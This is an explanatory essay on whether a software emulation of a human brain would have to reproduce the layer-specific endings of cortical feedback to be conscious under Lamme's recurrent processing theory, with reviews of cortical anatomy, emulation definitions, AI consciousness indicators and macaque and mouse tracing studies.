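# Layer-specific cortical feedback and whether a conscious brain emulation must reproduce it

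## Cortical layers, feedback and brain emulation: the terms of the question

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a few millimetres thick in humans, and much of perception depends on it. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface down. Signals from the senses enter a sensory area mostly at layer 4, in the middle. Feedback signals, which return from areas further along, mostly end above and below layer 4. Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, ties sensory experience to the interaction between these feedback signals and the areas they return to. How much of this layered arrangement would a software copy of a brain have to keep to count as conscious under Lamme's theory?

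### Six layers and one kind of cell

Layer 1, at the surface, has very few cell bodies. In mice it is only about 100 micrometres deep, according to *Layer 1 of somatosensory cortex*, and its few cells are all inhibitory interneurons, which damp the activity of their neighbours. Axons (the fibres that carry a cell's output) and dendrites (the branches on which a cell receives input) fill the rest, and most of those dendrites belong to cells in deeper layers. Layers 2 and 3, which anatomists often treat as one, contain many of the cells that send signals to other cortical areas. Small, densely packed cells make up much of layer 4, the main input layer of sensory areas. Layer 5 holds the largest cells, some of which project to other parts of the cortex and some to structures beneath it. Many cells in layer 6, at the bottom, project to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays most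 sensory signals to the cortex.

Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. In a pyramidal cell whose body lies in layer 5, short basal dendrites spread out around the body, while a single thick branch, the apical dendrite, extends up through the layers above and ends in a tuft of thin branches in layer 1. The cell therefore collects input at two places separated by most of the depth of the cortex. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* explains that input to the tuft arrives too far from the cell body to have much effect there by passive spread, so its influence depends on whether the dendrite can boost the signal on the way.

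The tall layer 5 cell is a textbook example, but many pyramidal cells look different. Rockland (2022), in *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections*, reports that in the visual cortex of monkeys only some layer 5 cells reach layer 1, and that the apical dendrites of layer 6 cells go no higher than layer 3. *Cell-type specific innervation of cortical pyramidal cells at their apical dendrites* describes almost all the pyramidal cells of layers 2, 3 and 5 as branching near the border between layers 1 and 2, which would let 80–90% of all cortical pyramidal cells receive input there. The two descriptions differ somewhat on layer 5, but in both, a large share of the cortex's excitatory cells have a branch near the surface.

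### A signal from the eye to V2 and back

When a person looks at the edge of a door, cells in the retina fire, and their spikes (brief electrical pulses) travel along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays vision. Cells there send axons to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, where they end mainly in layer 4. Activity then spreads to layers 2 and 3 of V1. Cells in those layers send axons to the next visual area, V2, where they also end in and around layer 4.

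V2 also projects back to V1. *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns* describes these returning axons as broad ribbons in layer 1 that can extend into layer 2 and upper layer 3, whereas the axons going up end in small patches. Other returning axons end in the deep layers, as Petro and Muckli (2017) show in *The laminar integration of sensory inputs with feedback signals in human cortex*. Through this feedback, V1 cells that responded to one short stretch of the edge can change their activity according to V2's response to a larger part of the scene. Rockland cites tracing work with viruses in which V2 axons contacted some of the V1 cells that project to V2, though how common such cells are was still unknown when she wrote.

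*Feedforward* connections run from areas nearer the senses to areas higher in the cortical hierarchy, and *feedback* connections run the other way. *Horizontal* connections run between cells within one area and are very numerous. Rockland estimates that about 80% of synapses (the contacts between cells) come from local excitatory cells. She also warns that the division between feedback to layer 1 and feedforward to layer 4 is not clear-cut. For instance, some feedforward axons from V2 to the motion area MT end in layer 1 as well as layer 4.

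### Driving and modulating input

Inputs can be classified by their direction or by their effect on the receiving cell. A driving input can make the cell fire by itself, while a modulating input changes how the cell responds to other input. A standard example is the lateral geniculate nucleus, in the visual thalamus. *Thalamic Circuit Diversity* notes that retinal axons account for only 5–10% of the synapses there, yet they determine what its cells respond to. Axons from layer 6 of V1 modulate the transmission of those retinal signals. Synapse counts are therefore a poor guide to which input drives a cell.

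Knowing that a cortical signal is feedback is not enough to determine what it does to a cell. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* adopts the common assumption that feedforward input drives and feedback modulates, but acknowledges that the evidence contradicts it, since feedforward connections that modulate and feedback connections that drive are both common. Both effects also occur within individual regions. For *Spectrotemporal signatures of driving- and modulatory circuits across cortical and subcortical networks*, O'Connell, Barczak and colleagues (2026) recorded from eight cortical and thalamic structures in awake macaques. A region's preferred kind of stimulus, such as sound for auditory cortex, made its cells fire. Other stimuli, and the animal's own eye movements, shifted the timing of the region's electrical rhythms without adding spikes.

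### Recurrent processing theory

When an image appears, a fast feedforward sweep carries signals up through the visual areas. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious no matter how far it travels, and that experience arises when higher areas send signals back and the areas begin to interact. On his view, this interaction within sensory cortex is sufficient for experience, even if the person never attends to the image or reports it. "Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) explains as what it is like for a subject to be in a given state.

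Nothing in the theory obviously rules out conscious software. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, presents the commitments of five theories as stated by their proponents. Lamme's entry under metaphysics is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it consists of. The entry adds that recurrent interactions happen to carry out the relevant functions in most brains. This leaves open how finely one should describe the function. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which scores AI systems against several views of consciousness, describes the perceptual version of the theory as calling for something "functionally analogous" to the brain's recurrent pathways, which could mean a loose or a close match.

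Loops alone may not be enough, because recurrent processing occurs all over the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) observes, a defender of the theory therefore needs to explain which kind or degree of recurrence counts. Two candidates for the additional requirement are the way cortical cells combine feedback with feedforward input and the layered wiring.

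### Whole-brain emulation

The usual definition of whole-brain emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. One scans a particular brain in detail and builds a software model so faithful that, when it runs, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They separate this from simulation, which only has to match outward results. Their formal version treats the brain as a system with a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I* and produces outputs by a rule *g*:

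x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its own rule of change is also *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of its states. Because the states can be relabelled, the two systems can have very different physical layouts. But the definition requires someone to choose first which features of the brain go into *x*. If *x* lists only which cells are firing, the voltage in an apical tuft is not compared. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call the question of which properties are relevant "a crucial issue".

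The more recent *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, although the report's website gives 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume. The website's list of minimum properties includes an accurate map of synaptic connections, a diversity of cell types, and "at least point neurons". A point neuron is a model cell with no spatial extent, which adds all its inputs in one place. A compartmental neuron has separate parts, such as a cell body and an apical tuft, each with its own voltage. A program could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation without modelling any apical dendrites. This is not an oversight given the report's scope, which excludes questions of consciousness.

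Nobody has emulated a mammalian brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Computer models with as many neurons as a human brain do exist, but the Fudan University group that ran one in 2024 had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

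### What a layer is in a program

A cortical layer is a physical location in brain tissue. A program has no physical depth, so "layer 5" in a program is only a record of where a cell body or synapse lay in the scanned brain. The question is then what role that record plays in the computation.

Sometimes a layer label is only a construction aid. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* covers 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex and sorts the cells of each area into layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6, except in one area that lacks layer 4. It has no layer 1 population. The labels help to set how many cells each population has and which populations connect to which. Once every connection is listed with its strength and delay, the labels could be deleted without changing any spike. In a compartmental model, however, the position of a synapse may determine whether its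 signal enters at the tuft or near the cell body, so moving the synapse could change when the cell fires.

This suggests three different demands that one might place on an emulation under Lamme's theory.

The *loop requirement* is that higher areas influence the earlier areas that activated them, by any route. The V1 model in *Perceptual Decision Making "Through the Eyes" of a Large-Scale Neural Model* does not meet it, because its 4,096 point neurons, which stand for a small patch of layer 4, excite and inhibit one another but receive no input from higher areas. Horizontal connections also count as recurrent in Lamme's diagram in Mudrik and colleagues, so on a broad reading of the theory even this model has some recurrence. The model of visual masking in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* meets the requirement, because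 its V1 and V2 connect in both directions. If the same loop were built from point neurons, each cell would respond to the sum *a* + *b*, where *a* is its total feedforward input and *b* is its total feedback. How much of the sum came from each source would make no difference to the cell. Such a system would meet the loop requirement but not the next one.

The *two-input requirement* is that cells receive feedback separately from feedforward input and combine the two in the brain's non-additive way. The response has to depend on *a* and *b* individually. For example, feedback might have little effect alone but a large effect when it arrives with feedforward input. Petro and Muckli suggest building a pyramidal cell's two integration sites into an artificial neural network to see whether this helps with tasks such as visual recognition. Such a network would meet the two-input requirement if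 its units combined their inputs as cortical cells do, even if it had no counterpart to the six layers.

The *layer requirement* is that feedback end in the same layers and on the same parts of cells as in the brain. An emulation could meet it by using compartmental neurons and assigning every synapse in the scan to the branch where it was found. The requirement is best understood as an addition to the other two, because a programmer could store the exact position of every synapse but have each cell add up its inputs as if they all arrived at one point, so that the stored positions had no effect.

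### Why the answer matters

*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states Lamme's hypothesis as a rule that any system is conscious if it feeds information back from later to earlier stages of processing, and unconscious if it does not. Taken literally, the rule makes feedback the only requirement, and a small model of V1 and V2 might already satisfy it. On a stricter reading, a point-neuron emulation of a whole human brain could describe the door in front of it and still have no visual experience. Excluding such an emulation requires that the right kind of recurrence be necessary for experience as well as sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes both claims to Lamme.

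Many philosophers think that a being capable of experience, especially suffering, has interests that others ought to consider. Zanichelli and colleagues list rapid testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments among the uses for emulations. If the emulations have experiences, these tests would be done on subjects whose interests may matter, but if they don't, restrictions meant to protect them would delay useful medicine without protecting anyone. Hardware costs push developers towards simpler model neurons. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest possible neurons, and adding separate dendritic compartments would require more.

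## What recurrent processing theory asks of feedback

Lamme developed recurrent processing theory from observations of how the visual cortex responds to a picture over a few hundred milliseconds. His requirements for feedback mostly concern when it arrives, which areas it links and what it does for perception. His 2006 and 2025 accounts do not mention cortical layers or dendrites, so any requirement about layers would have to follow from something else in them.

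### Four stages, and why experience comes at the third

In his section of Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme divides the brain's response to an image into four stages. In the first, which lasts roughly 100 milliseconds, the feedforward sweep extracts features such as motion, orientation and colour. In the second, the sweep may continue to frontal areas that prepare movements, reaching them by about 200 milliseconds. In the third, local recurrence, which starts around the same time, cells in higher visual areas send signals back to lower areas, where cells change their activity according to the wider scene. In the fourth, these interactions spread through much of the brain, and the person can hold the image in working memory and report it.

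Lamme classifies the stages by how far signals travel into the brain, which depends on attention, and by whether the processing is recurrent. In his view, only recurrence matters for experience.

| | Signals stay in visual areas | Signals also reach frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Stage 1: the cortex extracts features, without experience | Stage 2: the brain prepares responses, without experience |
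| Recurrent | Stage 3: the person sees the image | Stage 4: the person sees the image and can report it |

There is fairly direct evidence that the two feedforward stages are not enough for consciousness. The brains of anaesthetised animals still respond to simple and complex features. In awake people, researchers can hide a picture by masking it, which means showing a second picture almost immediately afterwards. A masked face still activates the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Recurrent signals, however, are present in awake animals but not in anaesthetised ones, and masking interrupts them.

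Choosing between the third stage and the fourth is harder, because an experiment normally counts an image as seen only if the subject reports it. Lamme relies on cases in which recurrence occurs without report. He took part in the monkey experiments behind *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), which found that V1 activity later than 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed when the animals missed a stimulus. There was already evidence that this late activity depends on feedback from areas beyond V1. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme writes that adding more catch trials, in which there was no figure to find, raised the monkeys' threshold for reporting a figure. The late signal then occurred even when they failed to report one that was there. In Mudrik and colleagues, he writes that this finding inspired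 his claim that recurrence is sufficient for experience.

The 2006 article also describes a human version. Volunteers watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels, while square figures sometimes appeared in the textured background. Half said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, but their brain signals still showed recurrent interactions between several visual areas.

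Lamme accepts that behaviour alone cannot settle whether the volunteers saw the squares and forgot them or never saw them. He therefore asks which feature of the fourth stage is responsible for experience. He doubts that it is frontal activity alone, because masked pictures can activate frontal cells too. He favours recurrence, partly because it makes connected cells active at the same time, which triggers the changes in synapses that underlie learning. He concludes that "we could even define consciousness as recurrent processing", but adds that he is defending the general approach, not claiming that this definition is ultimately correct.

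I find the case against purely frontal explanations stronger than the case for sufficiency.

The experiments show that recurrence can occur without a report, but they don't settle what the subjects saw. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness? (2010)*, a commentary on Lamme's work, gives reasons to doubt both. It argues that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene from the feedforward sweep alone, and it cites recordings of recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that subjects could not see. If it is right about gist, an emulation might have some visual experience without even having recurrent loops. Loops alone would not be enough for conscious vision if recurrent processing also occurs for unseen objects.

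None of these experiments, as Lamme describes them, depends on where feedback ends within an area. The monkey evidence is late activity in V1, and the evidence from the volunteers comes from EEG, MEG and fMRI, which measure the combined activity of very many cells. An emulation could reproduce these late changes with its feedback arriving in any layer, or with no layers at all.

### What Lamme says about function, structure and animals

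In Mudrik and colleagues' table of commitments, Lamme qualifies his functionalism with the phrase "with structural implementation". On his wording, even recurrence is only how most brains happen to carry out the functions, although "structural" might suggest that anatomy matters. If the functions could, in principle, do without feedback, it would be odd for them to need it in layer 1.

The 2006 definition is stricter. If consciousness is recurrent processing, then a system without loops has no experience, however well it performs. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) separate loops from performance by "unfolding" a recurrent network, which means making a fresh copy of its cells for every time step. Instead of cell A exciting cell B and B exciting A again, the first copy of A excites a copy of B, which excites a second copy of A. Over any fixed number of steps, the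 unfolded network gives the same outputs as the original, but it has no loops. Someone who cares only about outputs should treat the two networks alike, but under the 2006 definition the unfolded one has no experience. Neither position gives a reason to copy the layers, since the definition is about loops and a network can give the same outputs without the layers.

Lamme's notion of recurrence has included horizontal connections as well as feedback since at least 2000, when *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, which he wrote with Pieter Roelfsema, attributed changes in cells' tuning to both. If horizontal connections alone can supply the recurrence that experience needs, then experience does not require feedback from higher areas, and the layer in which that feedback ends cannot be essential.

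His examples suggest a somewhat narrower view, however. He describes the third stage as an exchange between higher and lower areas, and he cites work by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues in which people consciously perceived a face only when the fusiform face area interacted with lower visual areas. Horizontal connections within the face area would not provide that interaction. So for at least some experiences, the required loop probably has to include feedback between areas, but the example doesn't show which route that feedback takes.

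The clearest evidence against a layer requirement is Lamme's remark, in his table, that the basic mechanisms of experience could be shared with other animals "up to insects". Insects have no neocortex, so if their recurrent circuits can support experience, six cortical layers are not necessary for it. Lamme says only that this could be so, and he gives no test for experience in insects. But anyone who defends a layer requirement as part of his theory has to reject a possibility he explicitly leaves open.

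The same entry adds that the content of experience depends on sensory and neural architecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *generic consciousness*, which concerns what makes a mental state conscious at all, from *specific consciousness*, which concerns what gives it one content rather than another. Layered feedback could affect what an emulation sees without affecting whether it sees anything. For example, if moving feedback from the tuft to the cell body changed how strongly V1 cells responded to the edge of a door, the emulation might see a fainter edge, or group the edge with the wall. An emulation of a particular person would then have different experiences from that person, which matters for some purposes even if the emulation is conscious either way.

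### The problem of trivial loops

Lamme's statements so far favour a permissive reading. But if recurrence is sufficient for experience with no further conditions, two neurons that excite each other have experiences, because they form a loop. Adding a third neuron further away even gives a crude version of the difference between local and widespread recurrence. A heater and a thermostat also influence each other in a circle, so they would have experiences too, as would a program of a few lines that imitates any of these systems. This is an awkward consequence for the permissive reading.

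In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme observes that many theories seem to imply a large degree of panpsychism, the view that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have conscious experience. One could accept this implication or look for "missing ingredients" that would put a lower bound on which beings or devices can be conscious. The mention of devices is relevant to emulation because it leaves open whether a machine could reach that bound.

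Layers, dendrites or a particular type of cell could in principle be such an ingredient. Lamme's 2006 and 2025 texts suggest several others:

- **Strength.** Lamme writes of recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", but he does not give a threshold.
- **Duration.** Recurrence keeps cells in higher areas active for longer, and the duration of activity in face-selective cells correlates strongly with how visible a masked face is. He proposes interrupting feedback to V1 with a magnetic pulse while recording from such cells, to find out whether prolonged activity could sustain experience without recurrence.
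- **Plasticity.** Recurrence triggers lasting changes in synapses, possibly through NMDA receptors, which Lamme proposes as a marker of recurrent processing.
- **Complexity.** Borrowing from Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, he points to networks whose parts interact strongly and which can enter a large number of states. On Tononi's account the cortex and thalamus form such networks, but the cerebellum does not.
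- **Perceptual organisation.** Recurrence lets cells that represent separate features combine them into objects and scenes.

Of the five ingredients, plasticity comes closest to requiring cellular detail, because it depends on specific synapses and receptors. But a programmer can give point neurons a learning rule, and can also build strong, lasting and complex interactions from them. If the thresholds are set high enough, all five ingredients would exclude a thermostat or a pair of neurons, but none would obviously exclude a large emulation without layers.

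Reading the claim of sufficiency more modestly can also avoid the problem of trivial loops. Closer to Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who denies that theories of this family take recurrent activations to be sufficient "by themselves". This fits how researchers normally define a neural correlate of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives David Chalmers's definition, in which a state of the neural system is sufficient for a conscious state "under conditions C". A pair of neurons in a dish does not meet the conditions under which anyone has tested Lamme's theory, so the theory need not imply that the pair is conscious.

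But the modest reading makes the verdict on emulations less certain. Every person and monkey in the experiments above had a layered cortex, living cells and a working thalamus. Any of these could be among the background conditions, and experiments in which they never vary cannot show which ones are. A defender of the layer requirement can say that recurrence is sufficient only in a layered cortex. Lamme's remark about insects counts against this, as does the lack of any stated reason for picking layers over the many other features these brains share. Still, the modest reading is the part of the theory most compatible with the layer requirement.

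### Recurrence as such, or recurrence that organises a scene

Much of the disagreement about what the theory requires is about whether recurrence matters in itself or because of what it does for perception. The 2006 definition favours recurrence in itself, while Lamme's 2025 section puts more weight on perceptual organisation. He argues that a theory of conscious vision has to explain why people see a unified scene although 30 to 40 visual areas process different aspects of it, and why they see inferred properties, such as shades of grey, when the eye receives only amounts of light. He gives the theory's key computational feature as organisation, integration and inference "by means of interactions between units representing individual features".

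An experiment by Fahrenfort and colleagues, which Lamme describes in the same section, illustrates the connection. They used Kanizsa figures, in which a few notched shapes make people see the outline of a larger shape that is not drawn. The researchers could tell from activity in visual cortex whether the notched shapes had high or low contrast, even when masking hid them. But masking disrupted the signal that distinguished arrangements that produce the illusion from arrangements that don't. The attentional blink, a period of about half a second after one target when people tend to miss another, did not disrupt that signal. Lamme takes this as evidence that integration depends on recurrence but not on attention. The experiment does not show that integration without recurrence would be unconscious, because masking interfered with recurrence, integration and visibility together.

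On the organising reading, a thermostat does not qualify, because it has no features to combine into a scene. A pair of neurons doesn't qualify either. A computer vision program might qualify if it separates objects from their background by passing signals back and forth between feature detectors, so the reading does not require a biological system. It is still stricter than the bare loop requirement, because feedback has to reach the right cells and change them in a way that helps combine features into a scene.

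Does that push towards the two-input requirement? Consider a textured square on a textured background. Feedback should strengthen the response of V1 cells whose patch of the image lies inside the square, but it should not make cells fire where the image is blank. This looks like a job for cells that treat feedback differently from feedforward input. A point neuron with a threshold can do a version of it, though. Let *a* be the feedforward input, *b* the feedback and *r* the firing rate, with

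r = max(0, a + b − 10).

With *a* = 12 and no feedback, the cell fires at a rate of 2. Feedback of 4 raises this to 6. If the image is blank, so that *a* = 0, the same feedback has no effect. The cell's response is misleading only when feedback is strong. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 16, it also fires at 6, as if it had detected texture and received moderate feedback. A network could avoid this confusion by using cells with separate inputs, but also by keeping its feedback weak or balancing it with inhibition. The organising reading therefore gives a reason to care about how cells combine their inputs, but it doesn't show that they must do it as cortical pyramidal cells do, and it gives even less reason to care about which layer the feedback arrives in.

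### Criteria for artificial systems

The 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, derives indicators for assessing artificial systems from several theories of consciousness. Two come from Lamme's theory: that a system's input-processing modules use algorithmic recurrence, and that they produce organised, integrated perceptual representations. These correspond closely to the two readings above, and neither mentions layers or any other anatomy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* praises the report and its 2025 successor but notes that both assume particular philosophical positions, such as computational functionalism, on which running the right computation is enough for consciousness. A reader who rejects that assumption cannot infer from these indicators that anatomy is irrelevant.

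*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* describes a statistical model with 13 "stances" on consciousness. Each stance treats some general features of a system as evidence, and recurrent processing is one of them. Another 206 more specific indicators provide evidence about the features. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator, and the model uses their estimates to update the probability that the system is conscious according to each stance. The paper lists recurrent processing theories among those that have not yet worked out necessary and sufficient conditions. It also acknowledges that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy any of the stances, and that it is unclear how strictly to apply requirements first developed for humans.

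Anatomy enters this model through a separate feature, biological similarity, which covers how much a system resembles biological systems associated with consciousness, especially in how they process information. Layered feedback might count as such a resemblance. But the definition focuses on general biological patterns rather than specific implementations, so an emulation with point neurons could probably get much of the same credit as one with full dendrites. More importantly, getting credit for resembling a brain is different from meeting a condition of Lamme's theory.

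*From cacophony to hierarchy* centres on the choice of detail and distinguishes five levels at which one can describe a system: behaviour, computations, internal causal structure, organisation as an organism, and relation to the environment. Its assessments of current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which levels one thinks are critical. The paper stresses that this range demonstrates sensitivity to assumptions and is not an estimate of the real uncertainty. A verdict on an emulation without layers would be sensitive to the same assumptions. Moving a synapse matters at the level of computation only if it changes what the system computes, but it could matter at the level of causal structure even if the outputs stay the same, because a signal that passes through a separate dendritic compartment follows a different causal path.

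Some assessments do appeal directly to anatomy. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) argue that large language models lack key features of the thalamocortical system, the network formed by the cortex and thalamus, that researchers have linked to awareness in mammals. Larkum also supports a theory that ties consciousness to apical dendrites. A whole-brain emulation would meet this objection better than a language model, because it would at least simulate a cortex and thalamus with connections in both directions. Whether it could leave out the cortical layers depends on which features of the thalamocortical system awareness requires, and answering that takes evidence about what feedback does to cells in the cortex.

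## Tracing studies: where feedback and feedforward connections end

How feedback can affect a cell depends partly on where the feedback axons contact it. Anatomists have learned most of what they know about these contacts from tracers, which are dyes, proteins or viruses that travel along axons. The results are often summarized as showing that feedforward connections end in layer 4 and feedback connections end in layers 1 and 6. The claim about layer 4 is fairly well supported, but the claim about layer 6 is too simple. It may be popular partly because people confuse the layers where feedback ends with the layers where it starts.

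### Two directions of tracing

Axon endings take up a *retrograde* tracer, and the axon carries it back to the cell body. Injecting one into V1 labels the cells that project to V1, including those in V2 and the thalamus, and so shows where the connections start. Cell bodies take up an *anterograde* tracer, which then fills the axon as far as its endings. Injecting one into V2 shows which layers of V1 the V2 axons end in.

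Both kinds of experiment produce lists of layers, so their results are easy to mix up. "Layer 6 is a feedback layer" could mean that cells in layer 6 of V2 send feedback to V1, or that feedback from V2 ends in layer 6 of V1. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the other, and only the second bears directly on the layer requirement.

### The rule about layer 4 and the SLN index

Early tracing studies in monkeys found that connections running from the back of the brain towards the front started mostly above layer 4 and ended in layer 4. Connections running the other way started mostly in the deep layers and ended outside layer 4. Rockland and Pandya proposed in 1979, by analogy with the axons from the thalamus, that the first group is feedforward and the second feedback (Markov, Vezoli and colleagues, 2013, *Anatomy of hierarchy*).

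Felleman and Van Essen turned this into a classification in 1991, using published results on hundreds of connections in the macaque. D'Souza and Burkhalter (2017) describe the criteria in *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication*. A connection counted as feedforward if it ended most densely in layer 4, even if it also reached other layers. It counted as feedback if it ended mainly in the superficial and deep layers, and as lateral if it ended fairly evenly in all layers. The scheme ordered the visual areas only loosely. A later analysis found about 150,000 orderings that fitted the same data equally well, because the categories didn't measure how far apart two areas were.

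Retrograde tracing supplied such a measure, the SLN index, which is the share of labelled cells that lie in the supragranular layers, meaning those above layer 4:

SLN = S / (S + I),

where S is the number of labelled cells above layer 4 in the source area and I is the number below it. Suppose that an injection in V1 labels 100 cells in some other area, 30 above layer 4 and 70 below. The index is 30/100 = 0.30. Most of the cells are in the deep layers, so this is a feedback pattern.

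Markov and colleagues calculated the index for macaques after injecting retrograde tracers into eleven areas. For feedback to V1, the index was 0.42 from V2, 0.30 from V4 (almost exactly as in the example), and only 0.10 from TEO and 0.02 from TEpd, which are further along in the temporal lobe. For feedforward connections from V1, it was 0.74 to V2 and 0.98 to V4. The values formed a continuous range with no obvious gap between feedback and feedforward, and V2's projection to V1 counts as feedback only by a modest margin.

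The index also places some areas unexpectedly. Part of the frontal eye field, a frontal region that helps control eye movements, projects to the visual area V4 with an index of 0.60, which makes the projection feedforward by this measure. "Higher" and "lower" are therefore partly products of the method, at least outside the early visual areas. The correlations between injection sites that support a single ordering were also generally poor for the frontal and parietal areas in the sample. The index doesn't show where axons end, because it counts only cell bodies in the source area.

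### Two feedback routes in the macaque

The index falls with distance because feedback travels by two routes with different reach. One starts in layer 2 and the upper part of layer 3 (layer 3A). It covers short distances and is precise, with neighbouring cells projecting to neighbouring points. The other starts mainly in layer 6, reaches further and is more diffuse. Both routes contain fewer cells at greater distances, but the number falls faster in the upper route, so distant areas send feedback almost entirely from their deep layers.

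Markov and colleagues tested the difference in precision by injecting two tracers of different colours into V1, 2–3 mm apart. In V2, V3 and MT, the region containing labelled deep cells was on average 12 times as large as the region containing labelled upper cells. In another experiment, they injected one tracer into V1 and the other into V4 to find out whether individual V2 cells project both backwards and forwards. Fewer than 1% of the labelled V2 cells carried both colours. In the upper layers, the feedback cells were in layers 2 and 3A and the feedforward cells were below them in 3B, but in the deep layers the two groups were mixed.

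There were about twice as many feedback pathways as feedforward ones. But the average feedforward pathway contained more cells, so the total number of cells projecting to an area did not differ significantly between the two directions.

The same group filled 46 of the V2 cells with dye to see their dendrites. Every cell in the upper layers had a tuft in layer 1, whichever way it projected. The layer 6 cells had none, as in Rockland's account. Of nine feedforward cells in layer 5, four reached layer 1 and three branched there. The layer 5 feedback cells did not reach it. Feedback that ends in layer 1 can therefore act directly on the tufts of many cells that send signals forward. It cannot act directly on the layer 6 cells that make up most of the feedback population, although it could influence them through other cells.

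Mice lack much of this order. D'Souza and Burkhalter describe retrograde tracing in LM, a mouse area that resembles V2, in which cells projecting back to V1 were intermingled with cells projecting to a higher area, mostly in layers 2 to 4. As in the macaque, very few cells projected in both directions, so the two kinds of cell can evidently be distinct without occupying separate layers.

### Testing the summary "layers 1 and 6"

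*Stream-specific feedback inputs to the primate primary visual cortex* (Federer, Ta'afua and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on where V2 axons end in V1. Older anterograde tracers also labelled V1 cells that project to V2, and anatomists could not easily distinguish the axons of those cells from feedback axons. Federer's group used a pair of viruses that made V2 cells fluoresce but labelled virtually no cell bodies in V1. They made 13 injections in five macaques and used four of them to measure the density of labelled axons in each layer.

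Feedback was densest in layer 1 and the top of layer 2, and in the deep layers, particularly layer 6 and the lower part of layer 5. Weaker projections reached the rest of layer 2 and the upper part of layer 3. Sublayers 4A and 4C received little or no feedback, and 4C is where most of the thalamic input arrives. Feedback axons passed through these sublayers on their way to the surface without branching, so a lack of access does not explain the gap. Sublayer 4B did receive feedback when the injection included certain parts of V2.

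Those parts are stripes that differ in their chemical staining and in the visual features their cells respond to. Injections confined to the "thin" stripes labelled almost no axons in 4B, and fewer in layer 6 than injections that also covered the "thick" and "pale" stripes. So feedback has no single set of target layers, even between one pair of areas. The stripes' axons also end in different places across the surface of V1. When Federer's group injected tracers of different colours into a thin stripe and a neighbouring pale stripe, the labelled patches in V1 alternated like the squares of a chequerboard.

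The layers where feedback ends also vary with distance. Reviewing earlier anterograde work in monkeys, Markov and colleagues report that feedback from a high area ends in layers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of areas in the middle of the hierarchy, but mainly in layer 1 of low areas, where the deep layers receive very little. The description "layers 1 and 6" therefore overstates the role of layer 6 in these long projections, and it omits layers 2 and 5 in the projection from V2 to V1.

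Feedback to mouse V1 ends in a similar two-band pattern. D'Souza, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network*, injected an anterograde tracer into V1 and nine higher visual areas in 23 mice. Of the 90 possible connections, 80 were dense enough to analyse. Feedback to V1 frequently favoured layers 1, 5 and 6, with much weaker projections to layers 2 to 4. To compare connections they used the ratio

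ODR = D₂₋₄ / (D₁ + D₂₋₄),

where D₁ is the average density of labelled axons in layer 1 and D₂₋₄ is the average density in layers 2 to 4. A high value means that a connection favours the middle layers. Projections from V1 to higher areas scored 0.61 to 0.88, and the returning projections scored 0.14 to 0.48.

The contrast was much weaker away from V1, so the textbook picture describes the edges of this network better than its middle. Connections between higher areas often spread through all six layers, with intermediate scores. The researchers estimated each area's place in the hierarchy and counted a connection as lateral if its two areas did not differ significantly in level. Lateral patterns were the largest group, with 66 examples, compared with 44 feedforward and 50 feedback. Most of the 80 connections were denser in layer 1 than in layers 2 to 4, including many that were not feedback.

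The ratio treats layers 2 to 4 as one block, so it cannot show that feedback avoids layer 4 specifically. It also leaves out the deep layers, because axons passing through them could be mistaken for endings. The evidence that mouse feedback ends in layers 5 and 6 therefore comes from how the tissue sections look, not from the ratio.

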